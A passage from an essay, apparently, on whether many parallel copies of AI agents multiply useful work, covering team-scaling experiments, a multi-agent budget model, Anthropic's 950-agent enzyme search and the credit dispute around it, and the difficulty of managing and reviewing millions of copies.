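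In *WybeCoder* (2026), where AI systems write programs together with proofs that a computer checks, teams made much better use of a large number of calls. Extra calls can all go to one system or be split between two independent copies. Splitting them became the better choice after about 22 calls for agents that worked through a problem in sequence, but only after about 1,200 for a team that divided the proof into smaller goals. Dividing the work well therefore made it worth putting more than 50 times as much computation into one joint attempt.

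Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between tasks. *PACE* cites an experiment in which using teams of agents improved results in gathering financial information, which can be done in parallel, but worsened them in software and planning tasks that had to be done in order. Amdahl's law would lead us to expect the same.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) examines in theory whether a fixed budget should go to one strong agent or many weak ones. In a simplified version of the problem, an agent's edge over guessing grows in proportion to x^β, where x is its share of the computation. If n independent agents share a budget B and vote, the strength of the result is proportional to

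√n × (B/n)^β = B^β × n^(1/2 − β)

Splitting a budget among many agents beats giving it all to one only if β is below one half. With β at 0.3, splitting it among 100 agents makes the result 2.5 times as strong. But this assumes the agents' errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 agents are equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones, and the result is less than half as strong as one agent's. Copies of the same model could easily do worse than a single agent, even when independent agents would do better.

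Most of these experiments involve small teams and tasks that one agent can finish. They do not test jobs that would take a single agent months.

### The search with 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the result of such a job. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the job was set up. Scientists asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents had a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. Agents could open new tasks while they worked.

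The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. It took 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens, an average of 227,000 per session. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

One report described an unusual arrangement in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, made up of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The array resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic called the new system ART. Nobody knows what it does, and Anthropic has not shown that the reverse transcriptase is active.

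In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why copies suit this kind of work. Ordinary search software looks for features that somebody chose in advance, so it misses other oddities. An expert reading the DNA might notice them, but no expert can read billions of sequences. Many copies can give a large number of sequences something like an expert's attention.

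Anthropic says the analysis would have taken an experienced scientist weeks to months. The analysis used 215.6 million tokens, which makes that plausible. At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on software tasks, that many would correspond to 27 to 270 days of human work, though the conversion may not hold for biology. By this measure, the copies clearly multiplied the amount of work done.

It is less clear whether the copies multiplied the chance of a discovery. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a supervising agent sent another to check a stretch of DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of enzymes, and that agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw letters. Anthropic then ran the search ten more times. The agents nearly always found the same enzymes, but they never read the DNA before the genes, so they missed the repeats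 every time. When researchers gave the sequence directly to the most capable models, they recognised the repeats in at least 90 percent of trials.

Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26 percent per search. If the true rate were 5 percent, Anthropic would need 59 searches for a 95 percent chance of finding the array again. One added instruction, to read the DNA beside every unusual enzyme, would probably have helped more than thousands of extra sessions, because the copies could recognize the pattern but shared a habit of not looking for it. That instruction is obvious only in hindsight, though, and the first search found something that nobody had told it to look for.

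### The dispute over the discovery

People disagree about how new the discovery was and how much credit the agents deserve. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes the work as done "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the scientists wrote the first instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents chose which leads to pursue. The article also reports that Dario Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

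Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* had already described such an enzyme, and a non-coding region beside it, in one virus. The agents' contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the partner gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, raised a more serious challenge. In a CNN story from October 2026, carried as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. He had put drafts and analyses describing these systems into his private Claude account. Mestre does not claim that Anthropic took the work deliberately. He thinks the information could have reached the model through training,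 but considers it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic's description suggests. Anthropic did not respond to CNN. According to The New York Times, it had said in September that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, also doubts that the agents deserve all the credit. He points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists and its lead author used to work in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He thinks agents are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives the agents more credit, because they received a broad brief and had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

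If Mestre's work influenced the model, the case would be weak evidence that copies can make discoveries, though they would still have searched a huge database in a day. If the result depended on expert guidance, other people running 950 agents might not get similar results. If Mestre reached the same finding independently, then one researcher had already made it with Claude's help, without a coordinated search by hundreds of agents.

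Either way, most of the work remains after the search. Suppose the search would have taken a scientist 60 days and the experiments to find out what ART does take 300. Cutting the search to one day shortens the project from 360 days to 301, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. More agents would not shorten the experiments, because those need laboratories and people.

### More work and missing skills

So far the copies have had the abilities the job required, at least some of the time. But in Epoch AI's office test, even the two models that score highest on its index of general capability did not meet the standard for employees.

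An employer who finds a single copy of one of these models inadequate may still get acceptable work by running many copies, perhaps 1,000. If the model meets the employer's standard on one attempt in ten, 29 independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one acceptable draft. But someone would have to read up to 29 drafts to find it, which might take longer than writing the report. If the model always fails at the same part of the task, no number of attempts will help.

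In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, describes how uneven these abilities are. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It can still fall well behind people in important parts of a task. When he asked it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to local governments, and read public agendas from 201 cities and counties. A thousand copies could read the agendas of every local government in the country, but reading more agendas would not correct any misjudgment about whether people would pay for the newsletter.

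One reply is that human organisations routinely do work that none of their members could do alone. No engineer could design and build an airliner alone, but companies of fairly ordinary engineers do it. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced enormous mathematical tables with a workforce that mostly needed only to add and subtract. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and a small group of planners broke them into simple steps. By this argument, a system that falls short of an employee's standard might still meet it as part of a well-designed team.

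I would not be enough, however, for Prony to hire more people who could add.

The additions needed the mathematicians' skill to be useful. The engineers who build an airliner also differ from one another, because each has spent years learning something the others have not. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and gaps. Their owner can recreate part of that variety by giving them different documents, tools and notes, or by training some of them further. This should work when a job is too large for one copy but can be split into parts that a copy can do, like the proofs in *WybeCoder*. It is less promising when the copies can't tell which parts matter, since dividing the work depends on that skill.

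### Organising a million workers

Even capable workers are hard to organise in large numbers. Among 1,000 copies there are about 500,000 possible pairs, and among a million there are about 500 billion, so they cannot all consult one another. Organisations handle this with managers. If each manager supervises ten others, a million workers need 111,111 managers in six layers. If each layer passes on 90 percent of the important information it receives, only 53 percent reaches the top.

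Somebody also has to decide what a million workers should do. A thousand drones watching a city can all follow similar instructions, but a thousand researchers need different questions, a sensible order of work, and a way to avoid repeating one another's experiments.

This objection has some good answers. The managers could be copies too, so the owner would not have to recruit 111,111 people. Copies that share goals might also waste less effort on rivalry than human employees do. Some research divides into independent projects that need little management, and companies will probably have practised with thousands of agents before they have millions. But managers with the same weights as their workers would tend to overlook the same mistakes, and none of the team experiments comes near this scale.

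Human review of the results would also be a bottleneck. Reading a one-minute summary from each of a million copies would take one person almost two years without sleep. Agents can filter the results first, as they did in Anthropic's search, where 949 sessions produced 19 reports. At the same rate, a million sessions would produce about 20,000 reports, and scientists would still have to decide which of them to test in the laboratory.
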